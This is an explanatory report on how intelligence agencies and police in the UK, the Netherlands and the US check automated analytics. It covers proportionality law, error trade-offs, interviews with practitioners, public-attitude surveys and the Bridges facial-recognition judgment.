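# Quality assurance and human oversight of automated analytics in intelligence work

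## What are automated analytics, and where do people check them?

Intelligence agencies gather information about threats to a country and turn it into reports that ministers, police officers and military commanders act on. They now hold more data than their staff could read, so they use software to search, translate, filter and rank it. This is called automated analytics, the use of algorithms to analyse data and produce findings, with or without a person inspecting the results. Some of the software follows fixed rules written by a programmer, for example to search for a telephone number. Other software uses machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from examples.

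Agencies place controls on this kind of software because it makes mistakes and can examine the private lives of many people at once. Human oversight is the power and duty of people to authorise, inspect, correct or stop an automated process. Quality assurance is the planned testing and monitoring of data, software and finished intelligence against stated standards. Commissioners, courts and parliamentary committees supervise the agencies from outside. Most of the public evidence on how well these controls work comes from the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and the United States.

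This report follows the definition of automated analytics in *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023), a study for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science. The study warns against confusing automated analytics with automated decision-making, which in data-protection law means a decision about a person that rests solely on automated processing. For example, a program that finds a gun in a photograph on someone's phone has done analysis. If a detective then looks at the photograph and decides to search a house, a person has made the decision. The decision would be automated if the program's finding put the phone's owner on a no-fly list without anyone reviewing it.

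Agencies' assurances about human oversight tend to concern decisions. According to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, Michael Ellis, deputy director of the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), stressed that humans would continue to make the important decisions when he described the agency's plans for AI in April 2026. That assurance doesn't specify how much analysis happens before a person looks. If software puts forty names at the top of a list of ten thousand, it largely determines whom the analyst will read about, even though it has made no decision in the legal sense.

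### From a question to an action

Suppose investigators want to know whether a group of suspects is trying to obtain a firearm. They need authorisation, a formal permission that records why the act is lawful, before they intrude on anyone's privacy. An officer writes an application explaining what the agency wants to do, to whom, and why. In the UK, warrants to intercept communications, to interfere with devices such as phones, and to hold bulk personal datasets need approval from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), an independent body led by a senior judge.

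The agency then collects the data by intercepting messages, copying the contents of a phone or obtaining records from a company. The raw data is usually messy, so software removes duplicates, turns speech into text, translates foreign languages and puts everything into a common format. In the analysis stage, programs search for weapons in pictures, telling phrases in messages and links between accounts, and an analyst reads what they have flagged. The analyst writes a report that gives a judgement and the degree of confidence in it, and a colleague checks the draft against the agency's tradecraft standards, which are its rules for sourcing and reasoning. Finally, somebody acts on the report. The police may make an arrest, or investigators may ask for more data, in which case they should return to the authorisation stage.

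Software now does much of the preparation and first-pass analysis, and agencies have begun to use it in reporting. Much collection is also automated once a warrant is in place, since some warrants permit an agency to acquire data continuously. Authorisation and action are the steps agencies most firmly describe as human.

A pipeline is a chain of automated steps in which each step's output is the next step's input, so an error in one step can affect later ones. If the translation program renders a slang word for "pistol" as "tool", the later phrase search will miss the message, and the analyst will have no sign that anything went wrong. An analyst who checks only the final results cannot see what each step did.

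### Uses that agencies have confirmed

GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, commissioned a study from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank. The study, *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security* (Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva, 2020), sorted the possible uses of AI into three groups. Agencies could automate administration, including some of their compliance work. In cybersecurity, they could detect abnormal network traffic or malicious software and respond in real time. They could also support their analysts with "augmented intelligence", which covered machine translation, speaker and object recognition, filtering bulk material and studying an individual's behaviour. Babuta and colleagues found no use in which AI could replace human judgement, and they expected little from systems that try to predict what a particular person will do.

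Agency heads have since confirmed several uses that belong under augmented intelligence. In his speech *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, McCallum (2025), the head of Britain's domestic security service, described automated searches of images MI5 had collected to find the one with a gun in it. His teams also search large volumes of messages between suspects for a phrase that reveals an assassination plot. He gave no figures for how often these searches miss a weapon or flag a harmless object. In a May 2026 lecture, GCHQ director Anne Keast-Butler said her agency was embedding frontier AI (the most capable models available) deeper into its operations to enhance algorithms, translate, and find "needles in haystacks" faster (full text in ThePrint's *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace*, 2026).

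Ellis said that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time and had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He also described planned AI "coworkers" that would draft key judgements, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards and flag trends for analysts to review. It is uncertain how much people contributed to the AI-generated report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as written with no human involvement, a stronger claim than Defense One's. Neither article covers the report's subject or who, if anyone, checked it afterwards.

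Ellis promised that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his description, because the key judgements are the conclusions of an intelligence report. An analyst who starts with a machine's draft of those conclusions is doing a different job from one who starts with the evidence. His plan would also give software part of the quality check, since comparing a draft with tradecraft standards is part of a reviewer's job.

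A review by an inspector who has seen classified material is better evidence of how carefully an agency works than speeches by its leaders, which are weak evidence. *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026) is the public summary of one such review, which Horsley carried out as Inspector-General of New Zealand's two intelligence agencies. He found that they used AI to speed up slow processes, such as triaging large or unstructured data for further human analysis. Neither had enabled AI decision-making or relied on AI outputs for decisions. His findings cover two agencies that he judged to be cautious, and they do not show how larger agencies use AI.

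### The life of a tool

People can check an analytic tool at several stages of its lifecycle, not only when its results appear. Janjeva and colleagues divide this lifecycle into collection, preparation, training, testing and use.

To build a program that looks for guns in photographs, for example, developers first collect many pictures and prepare them, which includes labelling each one "gun" or "no gun". In training, the program adjusts its internal settings until its answers match the labels. The developers then test it on labelled pictures not used in training, because a program can do well on familiar examples and badly on new ones. Investigators should use it on a real suspect's phone only after that test. Privacy questions arise well before then, since the training pictures may show real people.

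The sequence has three caveats. First, an agency may buy or borrow a model that another organisation has already trained, so it can test the model but cannot control the training. A tool that does not use machine learning normally has no training stage. Second, collection and preparation may themselves involve AI, or may consist of querying data that stays on somebody else's computers. Third, analysts may study data to identify other sources, which the agency then targets for collection, so the last stage leads back to the first. Janjeva and colleagues mention this feedback loop but leave it out of their diagram.

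The loop matters a great deal for oversight. In the firearms case, a search of the suspects' messages might turn up an unfamiliar telephone number. If an officer has to apply for that number's records, a person will consider whether the new intrusion is justified. But if the software queries the next database by itself, someone can come under investigation without anyone having considered this.

### Necessity and proportionality

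The justification that an officer must give has a legal form. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, home and correspondence. A state may interfere with that right for purposes such as national security, but only where the law provides for it and where the interference is "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights reads "necessary" to mean a pressing social need, which is more than being useful, reasonable or desirable. English judges apply a test in four parts from *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury*, a 2013 case in which an Iranian bank challenged financial restrictions that the British government had placed on it:

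1. Is the objective important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. Is there a rational connection between the measure and the objective?
3. Could a less intrusive measure achieve the objective?
4. Does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the interests of the community?

An agency might have good reason to believe that someone in a city is making a bomb, and want a year of sales records for every customer of a pharmacy chain so that an algorithm can look for suspicious purchases. Preventing a bombing is clearly an important enough aim. The request is rationally connected to that aim if the bomb-maker could have bought the ingredients in those shops, but not if the agency already knows that he stole them from a factory. The plan is harder to defend if a less intrusive measure would work. The agency could ask the chain only for large sales of the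 two chemicals that interest it, and if that would work as well, requesting all the records is unlawful. Even if the narrower request would be useless, the agency must still weigh the danger of an explosion against exposing what thousands of people buy for their illnesses.

Janjeva and colleagues heard people in the field use "necessity" for two different parts of this test, the pressing social need and the absence of a less intrusive means. An official who has shown that bombs are dangerous may therefore believe he has shown that the dataset is necessary, even though he has not ruled out less intrusive means.

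The test structures a judgement but still requires one. In *Bank Mellat*, Lord Reed and Lord Sumption disagreed about whether a less intrusive measure was available and whether the balance was fair. Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon found in 2016 that legal experts' prior policy preferences appeared to affect whether they thought an action proportionate. When software does the analysis, the answers also depend on how well the software performs. A tool that seldom finds what it looks for has a weak connection to the objective, and nobody can weigh the balance properly without some idea of how many people the tool will wrongly flag. Applications for warrants should therefore include the tool's test results.

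### Collateral intrusion and two kinds of error

The pharmacy's other customers would suffer collateral intrusion, meaning a loss of privacy for people of no intelligence interest. This is unavoidable with a bulk dataset because, by definition, most of the people in it are of no interest. Some lawyers regard collateral intrusion as less serious than targeted intrusion, arguing that agencies barely process the irrelevant data before discarding it. How much is acceptable depends on the threat. An imminent attack may justify a method that intrudes on many bystanders and makes many errors, while a slow investigation with no deadline would not.

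A false positive occurs when the tool flags someone who is of no interest, and a false negative when it misses someone who is. Suppose the pharmacy data cover 500,000 customers, five of whom are involved in the plot. The algorithm detects four of the five and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everybody else. It will produce about 5,000 false positives along with its four correct hits, so roughly one flagged person in 1,250 is a plotter. Even with this low error rate, almost everyone flagged is innocent, because innocent customers vastly outnumber plotters.

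The developers can set the algorithm to demand stronger evidence before it flags anyone. If it then wrongly flags 0.1 per cent, the false positives drop to about 500, but it may now find only two of the plotters. No setting removes both kinds of error, so the choice of setting affects who is harmed by the mistakes. Earlier CETaS research, quoted by Janjeva and colleagues, found that analysts generally regard false negatives as the more serious error and accept more false positives when time is short. An agency that follows this preference will need people to go through long lists of flagged individuals.

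### What each safeguard can detect

An analyst who reads a list, an engineer who tests the program and a commissioner who inspects the agency look for different faults, and each misses some that the others could find, although officials often speak of oversight as a single thing.

Human oversight inside the agency is good at catching mistakes that are clear from context. An analyst can see that the gun in a photograph is a toy, or that the "shipment" in a message is a sofa. An authorising officer can refuse an application that is too broad, and a supervisor can switch a tool off. But analysts don't see the photographs that the program failed to flag, so their checks catch false positives and miss false negatives unless somebody also looks through a sample of the rejected material. A reviewer who handles a few cases also won't readily notice that a tool makes the same mistake about one group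 of people in thousands of other cases.

Quality assurance can find those patterns. Testers who run the program on pictures with known contents can count the guns it misses and the toys it wrongly flags, and they can repeat the test after an update. Their results hold only for data that resemble the test data, so tests on sharp studio photographs are little evidence of how the program handles blurred stills from a video. Testing also cannot establish whether the agency should have searched the phone, since a tool can be accurate on data that the agency had no right to examine. Horsley explains that an intelligence warrant in New Zealand would authorise the intrusion and not the use of AI as such, so a valid warrant is not evidence that the tool works well.

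External overseers can question an agency's account of itself and compare one authority with another, but their access, expertise and capacity are limited. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) records more than 300,000 applications and warrants authorised in a year and 393 inspections, across some 600 public authorities that include police forces and councils as well as the intelligence agencies. IPCO's budget for the following financial year was about 4 per cent lower. IPCO also learns of many errors from the authorities that made them. The intelligence agencies and the National Crime Agency reported more errors in 2024 than the year before, which could mean that they made more mistakes or became better at noticing them.

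An inspector can examine only what an agency records and hands over. In 2023 the then Foreign Secretary denied the Commissioner certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority, and the Commissioner obtained them only in September 2024, after he had challenged the decision. Poor filing can also obstruct an inspector. Horsley found guidance on AI spread across the New Zealand agencies' document systems, and some gaps in the documentation. With AI, inspectors also have to work out where to look. IPCO now uses a framework during inspections to identify which uses of AI fall within its remit. For technical advice, the Commissioner relies on a panel that Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* describes as a small group of academics, former spies and technical experts. The article names its chair as Muffy Calder, one of the three researchers behind the CETaS study.

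## Why do practitioners and the public want human oversight and quality checks?

Intelligence officers, their lawyers and members of the public all say that people should supervise automated analytics. Practitioners, meaning those who use surveillance powers or advise on them, talk mostly about missed threats and having to defend an intrusion later, while members of the public talk more about mistakes, unfair treatment and officials who blame the machine. These findings come from British interviews and surveys, which are fairly good evidence of what people want but weak evidence of which safeguards work.

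### What practitioners told researchers

Janjeva and colleagues (2023) held interviews and focus groups with 14 people between September 2022 and January 2023. The participants were from government agencies and law enforcement, along with lawyers outside government who knew the field. The researchers also invited them to work through three fictitious scenarios in which a practitioner has to judge whether an intrusion is necessary and proportionate. The sample is too small to represent everyone who does this work, and the researchers acknowledge its size and its shortage of academics and other outsiders. Nearly all the interviewees they quote are lawyers, so the study is better evidence of how legal advisers think than of how analysts do.

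An officer applies for a warrant before the intrusion happens, and so has to guess how useful the data will be. Janjeva and colleagues found that agencies differ in how often they revisit that judgement. Those that hold bulk data may do so repeatedly, because they apply new techniques to data they already have. Suppose an agency had good grounds to obtain a year of pharmacy records and search them for bomb ingredients. A year later, its engineers build a program that infers customers' illnesses from the same records. Running this program would collect no new data, but it would reveal far more about people's private lives, and the reasons in the original application would not cover that.

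Reassessment can also end a project. One law-enforcement lawyer said their organisation had stopped projects once it no longer thought they would achieve their aim. This is the right result under the legal test, because a measure that does not work has no rational connection to its objective. The study gives no details of these projects, so it is unclear how often this happens or how much personal data the organisation had processed before stopping them.

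People need records of what a project has done to tell when it is no longer justified. Janjeva and colleagues therefore treat auditable handling as essential, from a tool's purchase and configuration to its retirement. An audit log is a protected record of who or what performed which operation on which data, when and why. If a tool flags the wrong man, an inspector can use the log to look for the cause, which the wrong result alone would not show. For example, an officer may have lowered the match threshold during an emergency and nobody raised it again.

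Some participants also stressed the need to delete irrelevant data promptly, because this limits the intrusion of collecting it and reassures overseers. But an agency seldom knows at first how valuable a dataset will be, so it may delete something useful. Machine learning makes this harder, because developers may need to keep training data longer than operational data to retrain a model or return to an earlier version. Existing handling rules may not deal with this well, since agencies may have written them for data that people would read.

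Janjeva and colleagues also saw that case-by-case assessment can miss the combined effect of several tools. Ten tools may each pass the legal test when an officer considers them separately, yet reveal far more about a population when they feed into each other. The researchers suggest that organisations start by counting their automated systems, tracking how fast their data processing grows and mapping how the systems connect. That they recommended these basic steps in 2023 suggests the field had not yet widely adopted them.

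### The argument over numerical scores

Janjeva and colleagues found mixed views on using a score for intrusiveness to help make these judgements, with lawyers tending to have the most doubts. An agency could, for example, rate a search of somebody's messages at 70 out of 100 and require a senior officer's approval for anything above 50. One participant from law enforcement feared that a mathematical approach would create "false confidence", especially in middling cases where the details matter. Another pointed out that techniques can be combined. A phone's location history and contact list may each reveal little, but together they can show who attended a private meeting, so adding up two low scores would understate the intrusion.

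A lawyer outside government thought percentages could help an agency explain its case to the Judicial Commissioners, the senior judges who approve warrants. However, the same act may be justified in one investigation and unjustified in another, and the lawyer was unsure whether a formula could account for the difference.

These doubts concern scores for how intrusive an act is, because intrusion has no units to count. They give no reason to avoid measuring how often a tool is wrong, since a tester can count, for example, the guns that a program missed. Janjeva and colleagues responded to the doubts with a list of questions for practitioners, several of which cover accuracy and uncertainty. The list does not produce a total score.

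Participants seldom or never mentioned certain matters that bear on quality, such as whether a tool is a prototype, which has usually had less testing than a finished product, or how intrusion grows as a system takes in more people. The make-up of the sample may explain this, since a lawyer is less likely than an engineer to ask which version of a program is running. If the study had included more engineers, testing might have been more prominent among practitioners' reasons for trusting a tool.

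### Checks as protection for the agency

Practitioners also want checks for their own protection. An interviewee outside government told Janjeva and colleagues that a practitioner might internally assess three risks, although the law does not require it: an adverse outcome, a legal challenge, and damage to the institution if the outcome became public. The last two threaten the agency, whereas an adverse outcome may also harm the person whose data it searched. On this account, practitioners value an oversight body's approval partly because it protects them when the law is unclear.

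A government lawyer described overseers as quite sympathetic to new methods if the agency proposes appropriate protections and has consulted colleagues widely. This gives agencies a good reason to seek scrutiny early, while a tool is still easy to change. But it also tempts them to treat scrutiny as collecting signatures, because approval gives them a defence if something goes wrong, whether or not anyone tested the tool properly.

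### Missed threats and false alarms

The fear of missing an attack shapes how analysts want their tools to behave. *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis*, which Anna Knack, Richard Carter and Alexander Babuta published for CETaS in December 2022, found that analysts mind false negatives more than false positives. In the passage that Janjeva and colleagues quote, this preference holds with or without machine learning. It tends to be stronger under stress, time pressure and high stakes, when failing to act on a real threat could be much worse than acting on a mistaken one.

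Some designers build this preference into their software. *A sea change for intelligence analysis*, published by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes a tool that scores intelligence reports to help analysts decide which ones to read. The tool's designers biased it towards false positives, so when it errs, it is more likely to overrate a dull report than to underrate a critical one.

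This is a sensible design for a reading list, where a false positive wastes a few minutes. It becomes dangerous if somebody acts on a flag without checking it. Janjeva and colleagues note that counter-terrorism police have coercive powers and firearms, so a misdirected action can do irreversible harm. The more false positives analysts are willing to accept, the more an innocent person depends on somebody catching the mistake before police act.

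Checking the results takes a lot of work. In the pharmacy example from the previous section, the algorithm flagged about 5,000 innocent customers along with four plotters. If one analyst spends ten minutes on each name, the list will take over 830 hours, or about 21 working weeks. An agency doesn't have that long in an emergency, but it can assign more analysts, spend less time on each name or read only the top of the list. Analysts therefore have the least time to find false positives in emergencies, when they also accept more of them.

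The two errors also harm different people. If a tool misses a plotter, the public may suffer an attack and the agency may face an inquiry. If it flags an innocent customer, that customer suffers most of the harm and may never learn why the agency took an interest. Analysts will naturally give more weight to the mistakes they have to answer for, which is a reason to have someone else examine false positives. This also serves the agency because, as Janjeva and colleagues point out, too many false positives draw investigators away from the real culprits.

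A person who checks flagged cases needs to know how far to trust the tool. In UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, a trade-press account of the 2022 study, Anna Knack describes how difficult it is for developers to give analysts the right amount of technical information about a model's performance to keep their trust at an appropriate level. Analysts who trust the model too much will accept its false positives, and those who trust it too little will ignore its correct warnings. The study recommended that analysts take part in prototyping and testing, where they could see the model fail before they depend on it. Experiments, rather than interviews, are needed to establish whether reviewers do catch a machine's mistakes.

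### Ministers and officials who rely on the result

People who act on intelligence reports usually cannot inspect the analysis behind them. A later CETaS project looked at what they need before they will rely on intelligence that came partly or wholly from machine learning or generative AI. GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for the British government, commissioned the project. According to the trade association techUK (2024), the research took seven months and covered assessment bodies, intelligence agencies and other government departments.

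In their foreword to CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), the heads of the Joint Intelligence Committee and GCHQ wrote that questions of bias, robustness and source validation apply to AI systems just as much as to more traditional sources. Intelligence officers have long asked whether an informant had access to what he described and whether he had a motive to lie. By the same reasoning, they should ask what data a model was trained on and whether it performs well on the kind of material they are analysing.

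*Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* reports that national security decision-makers require a high level of assurance about an AI system's performance and security before they will base decisions on its output. Without a robust assurance process, they were generally more confident in AI's ability to identify events than to determine their causes. For example, they might accept that a program had spotted forty tanks moving towards a border, but not its explanation of why the tanks had moved. An analyst can check the count against the photographs, but a claim about motives is much harder to verify.

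The study leaves the intelligence body that writes an assessment responsible for evaluating the accuracy and error rates of the methods used. A minister who asks for assurance therefore depends on the agency to test its own work. That may be unavoidable with secret systems, but it gives ministers a reason to want someone outside the agency to review the tests too.

### What the public supports

Janjeva and colleagues recommended regular surveys of public attitudes to intrusion by automated analytics, and two of them then helped to carry one out. For *UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing*, Powell, Oswald and Janjeva (2025) combined a national survey with a citizens' panel of 33 people. The survey shows how common a view is, and the panel gives a better idea of why people hold it.

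The polling company Savanta interviewed 3,035 UK adults online between 31 October and 25 November 2024, according to its summary, *Perceptions of Automated Data Sharing for National Security* (2025). It weighted their answers to match the adult population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and occupation. It also surveyed a booster sample of 519 people aged 18 to 24, which it weighted separately. Some press reports give the combined total of 3,554.

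Support depended heavily on why the agency wanted the data. The figures below appear in Biometric Update's *8 in 10 Brits support biometrics, personal data collection for national security* and in *Study identifies attitudes towards personal data processing for national security*, a press release from Oswald's university, Northumbria.

| Purpose for which agencies collect and process personal data | Support |
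|---|---|
| Investigating terrorism and serious crime | 79% |
| Detecting foreign government spies | 75% |
| Investigating a crime with a suspected connection to the person | 69% |
| Shaping the agencies' long-term strategy and policy | 52% |
| Creating automated tools to predict future behaviour | 42% |
| Sharing data with commercial organisations | 28% |

People were divided over using personal data to create predictive tools, with 42 per cent in support, 28 per cent opposed and about 30 per cent taking neither side. Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns* reports Oswald as saying that only one in ten people supported such tools. That cannot be the overall level of support if her university's press release is correct. It might be the share who strongly supported the tools, or the answer to a different question, but the article does not explain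 it, and only Savanta's data tables could show where it came from. Biometric Update also gives 42 per cent, but it probably took the number from the same press release, so it does little to confirm the figure.

The public and practitioners seem to disagree about training data. Some interviewees in the 2023 study argued that using data to improve a knowledge base is less intrusive than using a tool to reach a conclusion about a particular person. Survey respondents were much more willing to support investigating a suspect than creating a predictive tool. Both views make sense. A lawyer may reason that nobody gets arrested because their photograph was in a training set, while a member of the public may be thinking about what the finished tool will do and to whom. The survey's wording makes it hard to tell how much respondents objected to the training itself, because they might have been happier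 to see their data train a translation program than one that predicts behaviour.

Support also varied between groups. According to Northumbria University and Biometric Update, 49 per cent of people aged 18 to 34 supported national security agencies processing public social media posts, compared with 61 per cent of those aged 55 and over. Support was 52 per cent among adults whom the survey classed as vulnerable and 62 per cent among the rest. For every type of data in the survey, including public posts, more than a fifth of adults opposed processing by national security agencies and more than a quarter opposed processing by the police. Some people therefore object to such processing even when the data is already public.

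Many respondents were judging organisations they knew little about. Computer Weekly reports that 61 per cent understood the agencies' work "slightly" or "not at all", while 7 per cent felt they understood it "a lot". According to Tech Monitor, only 15 per cent were fully aware that agencies can gather information about UK residents without their knowledge. People who have never heard of a power can still have an opinion on it, but that opinion may change quickly when they learn how an agency uses it.

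### The panel's conditions

The citizens' panel was willing to accept machine learning in national security work if agencies could assure it of accuracy, fairness, safeguards and human oversight. Neither the panel nor the survey respondents clearly preferred processing by people or by machines. Powell and colleagues conclude that the public does not see automated processing as inherently less intrusive than human processing, a point on which lawyers disagree. The researchers also found that people care as much about accuracy and fairness as about privacy.

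This weakens an argument agencies might make, that senders lose little privacy when software reads millions of messages so that no human has to. Even if that is right, it addresses only one of the public's concerns. Someone whom the software wrongly links to a terrorist group will not be much reassured that nobody read his messages first.

Oswald says in the Northumbria University release that many people assume the agencies receive minimal oversight, and were surprised and reassured to learn what an agency has to do before it collects data. Powell and colleagues infer that better public knowledge of the oversight regime would probably increase trust significantly. This is plausible, but people were reassured by learning about procedures, and a requirement such as a warrant can reassure people whether or not the agency complies with it. Trust based on knowing the rules could fall just as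 quickly when people hear that an agency broke them.

### A larger survey about the police

A second British study covered police AI, which people are more likely to encounter than the work of MI5. CENTRIC, a security research centre at Sheffield Hallam University, surveyed 10,114 people aged 14 and over between April and June 2025 for its *Citizen Consultation on the Police Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Qualtrics, a company that runs online survey panels, recruited the respondents.

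The sample is large but does not mirror the UK population. About 15 per cent of respondents lived in Scotland, which has roughly 8 per cent of the UK's population, and 19 per cent were aged 18 to 24, about twice that group's share. The published report describes no weighting to correct for this. In the CETaS survey, younger adults were less supportive of data processing, so an unweighted sample with many young people might understate national support. The percentages from this sample are best read as approximate, but its make-up alone is unlikely to explain the larger differences between questions.

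Trust differed according to who makes the decision. While 54.9 per cent of respondents trusted the police to use AI to support their decisions, only 36 per cent trusted AI to make its own decisions in policing tasks, and a slightly larger share distrusted it. Respondents' strongest worry was that the police would blame AI when something went wrong. They worried more about errors that would harm particular groups than about errors that might affect them personally.

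CENTRIC also described 32 possible uses of AI and asked about each. Acceptance ranged from 27.4 per cent for answering emergency calls to 62.4 per cent for identifying people who sexually exploit children. The descriptions may have influenced the answers. In the exploitation case, respondents read that police already knew of a child at risk, while the emergency-call case mentioned no benefit. A caller in danger might well have preferred an AI operator to a long wait for a human one, but the question did not include that comparison.

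Respondents wanted independent oversight for uses they disliked and for many that they accepted, which suggests that people expect somebody to supervise even the tools they want the police to have. The share who expected strong oversight ranged from 36.7 per cent for software that buys police uniforms to 63.7 per cent for software that reviews evidence and writes case summaries.

Political values affect how much weight people give these concerns. NatCen's *BSA 42* (2025), part of the British Social Attitudes survey, found that people with left-wing or libertarian views care more about AI's effect on fairness and accuracy than those with right-wing or authoritarian views. People with authoritarian views were also more positive about facial recognition in policing. But support for regulating AI was broadly similar across the political divides. An agency is therefore likely to find wide agreement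 on having rules, but much less on how many errors those rules should tolerate.

### Four reasons for wanting a check

Practitioners and the public may ask for the same safeguard but expect different things from it. Some want fewer wrong answers, including analysts who fear missing a plot, ministers who cannot inspect the analysis, and citizens who might be flagged by mistake. Testing a tool on cases with known answers helps reduce errors, as does having an analyst return to the original evidence.

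Fairness concerns who suffers from the wrong answers. Suppose a translation program handles 9,000 messages in standard Arabic and 1,000 in a regional dialect. It mistranslates 1 per cent of the standard messages (90) and 10 per cent of the dialect messages (100). The overall error rate is only 1.9 per cent, but a dialect speaker's message is ten times as likely to be wrong. An agency that publishes only the overall rate will reassure people about accuracy while hiding the unfairness.

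Accountability was central to the answers that CENTRIC collected. It requires a person who could have refused and who must later explain why they did not. Adding a human reviewer does not guarantee this. If an agency gives a junior officer at the end of a pipeline thirty seconds for each case and no view of the earlier steps, the officer will take the blame for decisions that the software effectively made. That would be no more just than the police blaming the machine, which respondents feared.

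Legal defence is mainly a concern for practitioners. An agency that expects a challenge in court wants a written application, reasons for its decisions and approval from an oversight body. These records also benefit the public by helping to hold officials to account.

### Why popular safeguards might not work

All this evidence concerns what people say they want, and none of it measures whether a safeguard reduces errors. If an agency required an officer to confirm every match its software finds, the rule would meet the citizens' panel's request for human oversight. But if the officer confirmed every match without looking, the rule would remove no errors, and people who knew only that it existed would approve of it just as much. To find out whether the rule works, researchers would have to give officers some false matches and count how many they reject.

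Survey questions also tend to leave out the drawbacks of a safeguard. CENTRIC asked whether AI systems in policing should have to undergo an accountability process before deployment, and 75.5 per cent said they should. The question did not mention delays or expense, and few people would object to accountability in the abstract. CENTRIC also develops accountability tools for the police, so it has an interest in the answer. A law-enforcement participant in the 2023 study by Janjeva and colleagues argued the other side by asking whether people worry more about intrusive methods or about a child dying because the police did not use the technology. Neither question measures how much delay the public would accept for a given reduction in errors.

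People may also undervalue a safeguard because they would never use it themselves. CENTRIC asked how far five measures would increase trust in police AI, and explaining and justifying its use came last. Only 30.4 per cent said this would give them considerable or very high trust, compared with 40 per cent for effective accountability. Yet an explanation may let an analyst see that a program matched two men because they wore the same jacket. According to UKAuthority, the 2022 study of human-machine teaming recommended different explanations for data scientists, analysts and oversight bodies, because each needs to know different things. An agency that chose its safeguards by public trust alone would give explanations the lowest priority, and its analysts would be less likely to notice such errors.

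## What does the law require when a machine does the analysis?

Under surveillance law, an agency must provide more justification the further it intrudes on someone's private life. Lawyers who work with the agencies disagree about how intrusive it is when software analyses personal data and no person sees the results. The answer affects how much an agency has to prove before it runs a program over a large dataset, and where in a pipeline the law requires a person to be involved.

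### Processing that nobody sees

A government lawyer interviewed by Janjeva and colleagues accepted that selection by machine invades privacy, but thought it important that no person sees the material in the early stages. If a program searches two million messages and shows an analyst 300 of them, nobody at the agency learns about the debts, affairs and illnesses mentioned in the rest. In a RUSI study, Babuta and colleagues set out a related argument that AI can target searches more precisely and so draw in fewer people of no interest.

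This argument assumes that analysts would otherwise have read the messages. At a minute each, two million messages would take one analyst more than 33,000 hours. Without the automated search, often nobody would go through them, and in those cases the software has made possible an intrusion that the cost of labour used to prevent.

Babuta and colleagues also described the opposing view, that collecting, storing and processing data is intrusive whether a person or an algorithm does it. On this view, the pharmacy's customers would lose privacy as soon as the agency obtained their records, before any program searched them. Software can also infer facts that nobody recorded. Janjeva and colleagues note that some people consider communications data (who contacted whom, when and from where) less intrusive than reading messages, while others argue that the conclusions an agency can draw from it are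 just as intrusive. For example, calls to a cancer clinic, a solicitor and an estranged brother on the same afternoon reveal a good deal about the caller, even if the agency doesn't know what was said.

A law-enforcement lawyer in the same study proposed, as a compromise, that an agency should not let a computer do anything it would not let a person do. The agency could argue that the computer is the less intrusive choice only after passing that test. The rule is useful for tasks that people could do, such as reading a suspect's letters. It gives less guidance on comparing every face in a city with a million photographs, because no team of officers could have done that and so nobody had to decide whether to allow it.

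The disagreement is about what privacy protects people from. If the harm is that another person learns your secrets, processing that no person sees does little harm until somebody looks. If the harm is that the state gains the means to act against you, a stored and searchable record does harm from the start, and a program that puts your name on a list does more harm. Intelligence agencies collect information to act on it, so the second account fits their work better, although the first explains why many people would rather have a program than a neighbour read their messages.

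### Bridges and the sum of small intrusions

In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), the English Court of Appeal had to decide how much weight to give to processing that no person sees. Ed Bridges, who lived in Cardiff, complained that police had used live facial recognition near him in December 2017 and March 2018. The software measured each passing face, compared it with a watchlist and deleted the measurements almost at once if it found no match. An officer reviewed the images only when the software flagged a possible match.

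The judges treated the scan as a negligible interference with Bridges's rights under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. He argued that they should also weigh the effect on everyone else who had walked past. The force had used the system about 50 times in two years and might have scanned some 500,000 faces. The court refused, reasoning in a passage that Janjeva and colleagues quote that an impact of very little weight does not become weightier because other people experience it too, and that the balance is "not a question of simple multiplication".

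Critics answer that such systems place whole groups under surveillance, so intrusions that look negligible one at a time may add up to something disproportionate. The court's method also compares the benefit of scanning the whole crowd with the intrusion on one man, though scanning him alone would be almost worthless to the police. If the benefit covers 500,000 faces and the intrusion only one, the balance will favour the police however large the crowd becomes.

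The court did not add up the intrusion on everyone scanned, since Bridges had complained only of the effect on himself. One lawyer gave Janjeva and colleagues another reason, which is that an agency cannot add up all the collateral intrusion and conclude that it outweighs somebody's right to life. States may also breach Articles 2 and 3 of the Convention, which protect life and prohibit torture and inhuman treatment, if they fail to take reasonable measures against a real and immediate risk. If intrusions were simply added together, enough trivial scans could outweigh the rescue of a kidnapped child. This is a good argument against simple addition, but it does not justify ignoring the number of people affected, to which Parliament has already given some weight by creating special rules for bulk datasets.

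*Bridges* is of limited help to an agency that stores what it collects. The police system discarded data on unmatched faces almost immediately, whereas an agency may keep a bulk dataset for months or years and run new programs on it.

Bridges won on other grounds too. The force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras, and its assessment of the data-protection risks was deficient. It had also never tried to find out whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. The force pointed out that an officer checked each match before anyone acted on it. The judges did not accept this as a substitute for investigating bias, because people also misidentify faces.

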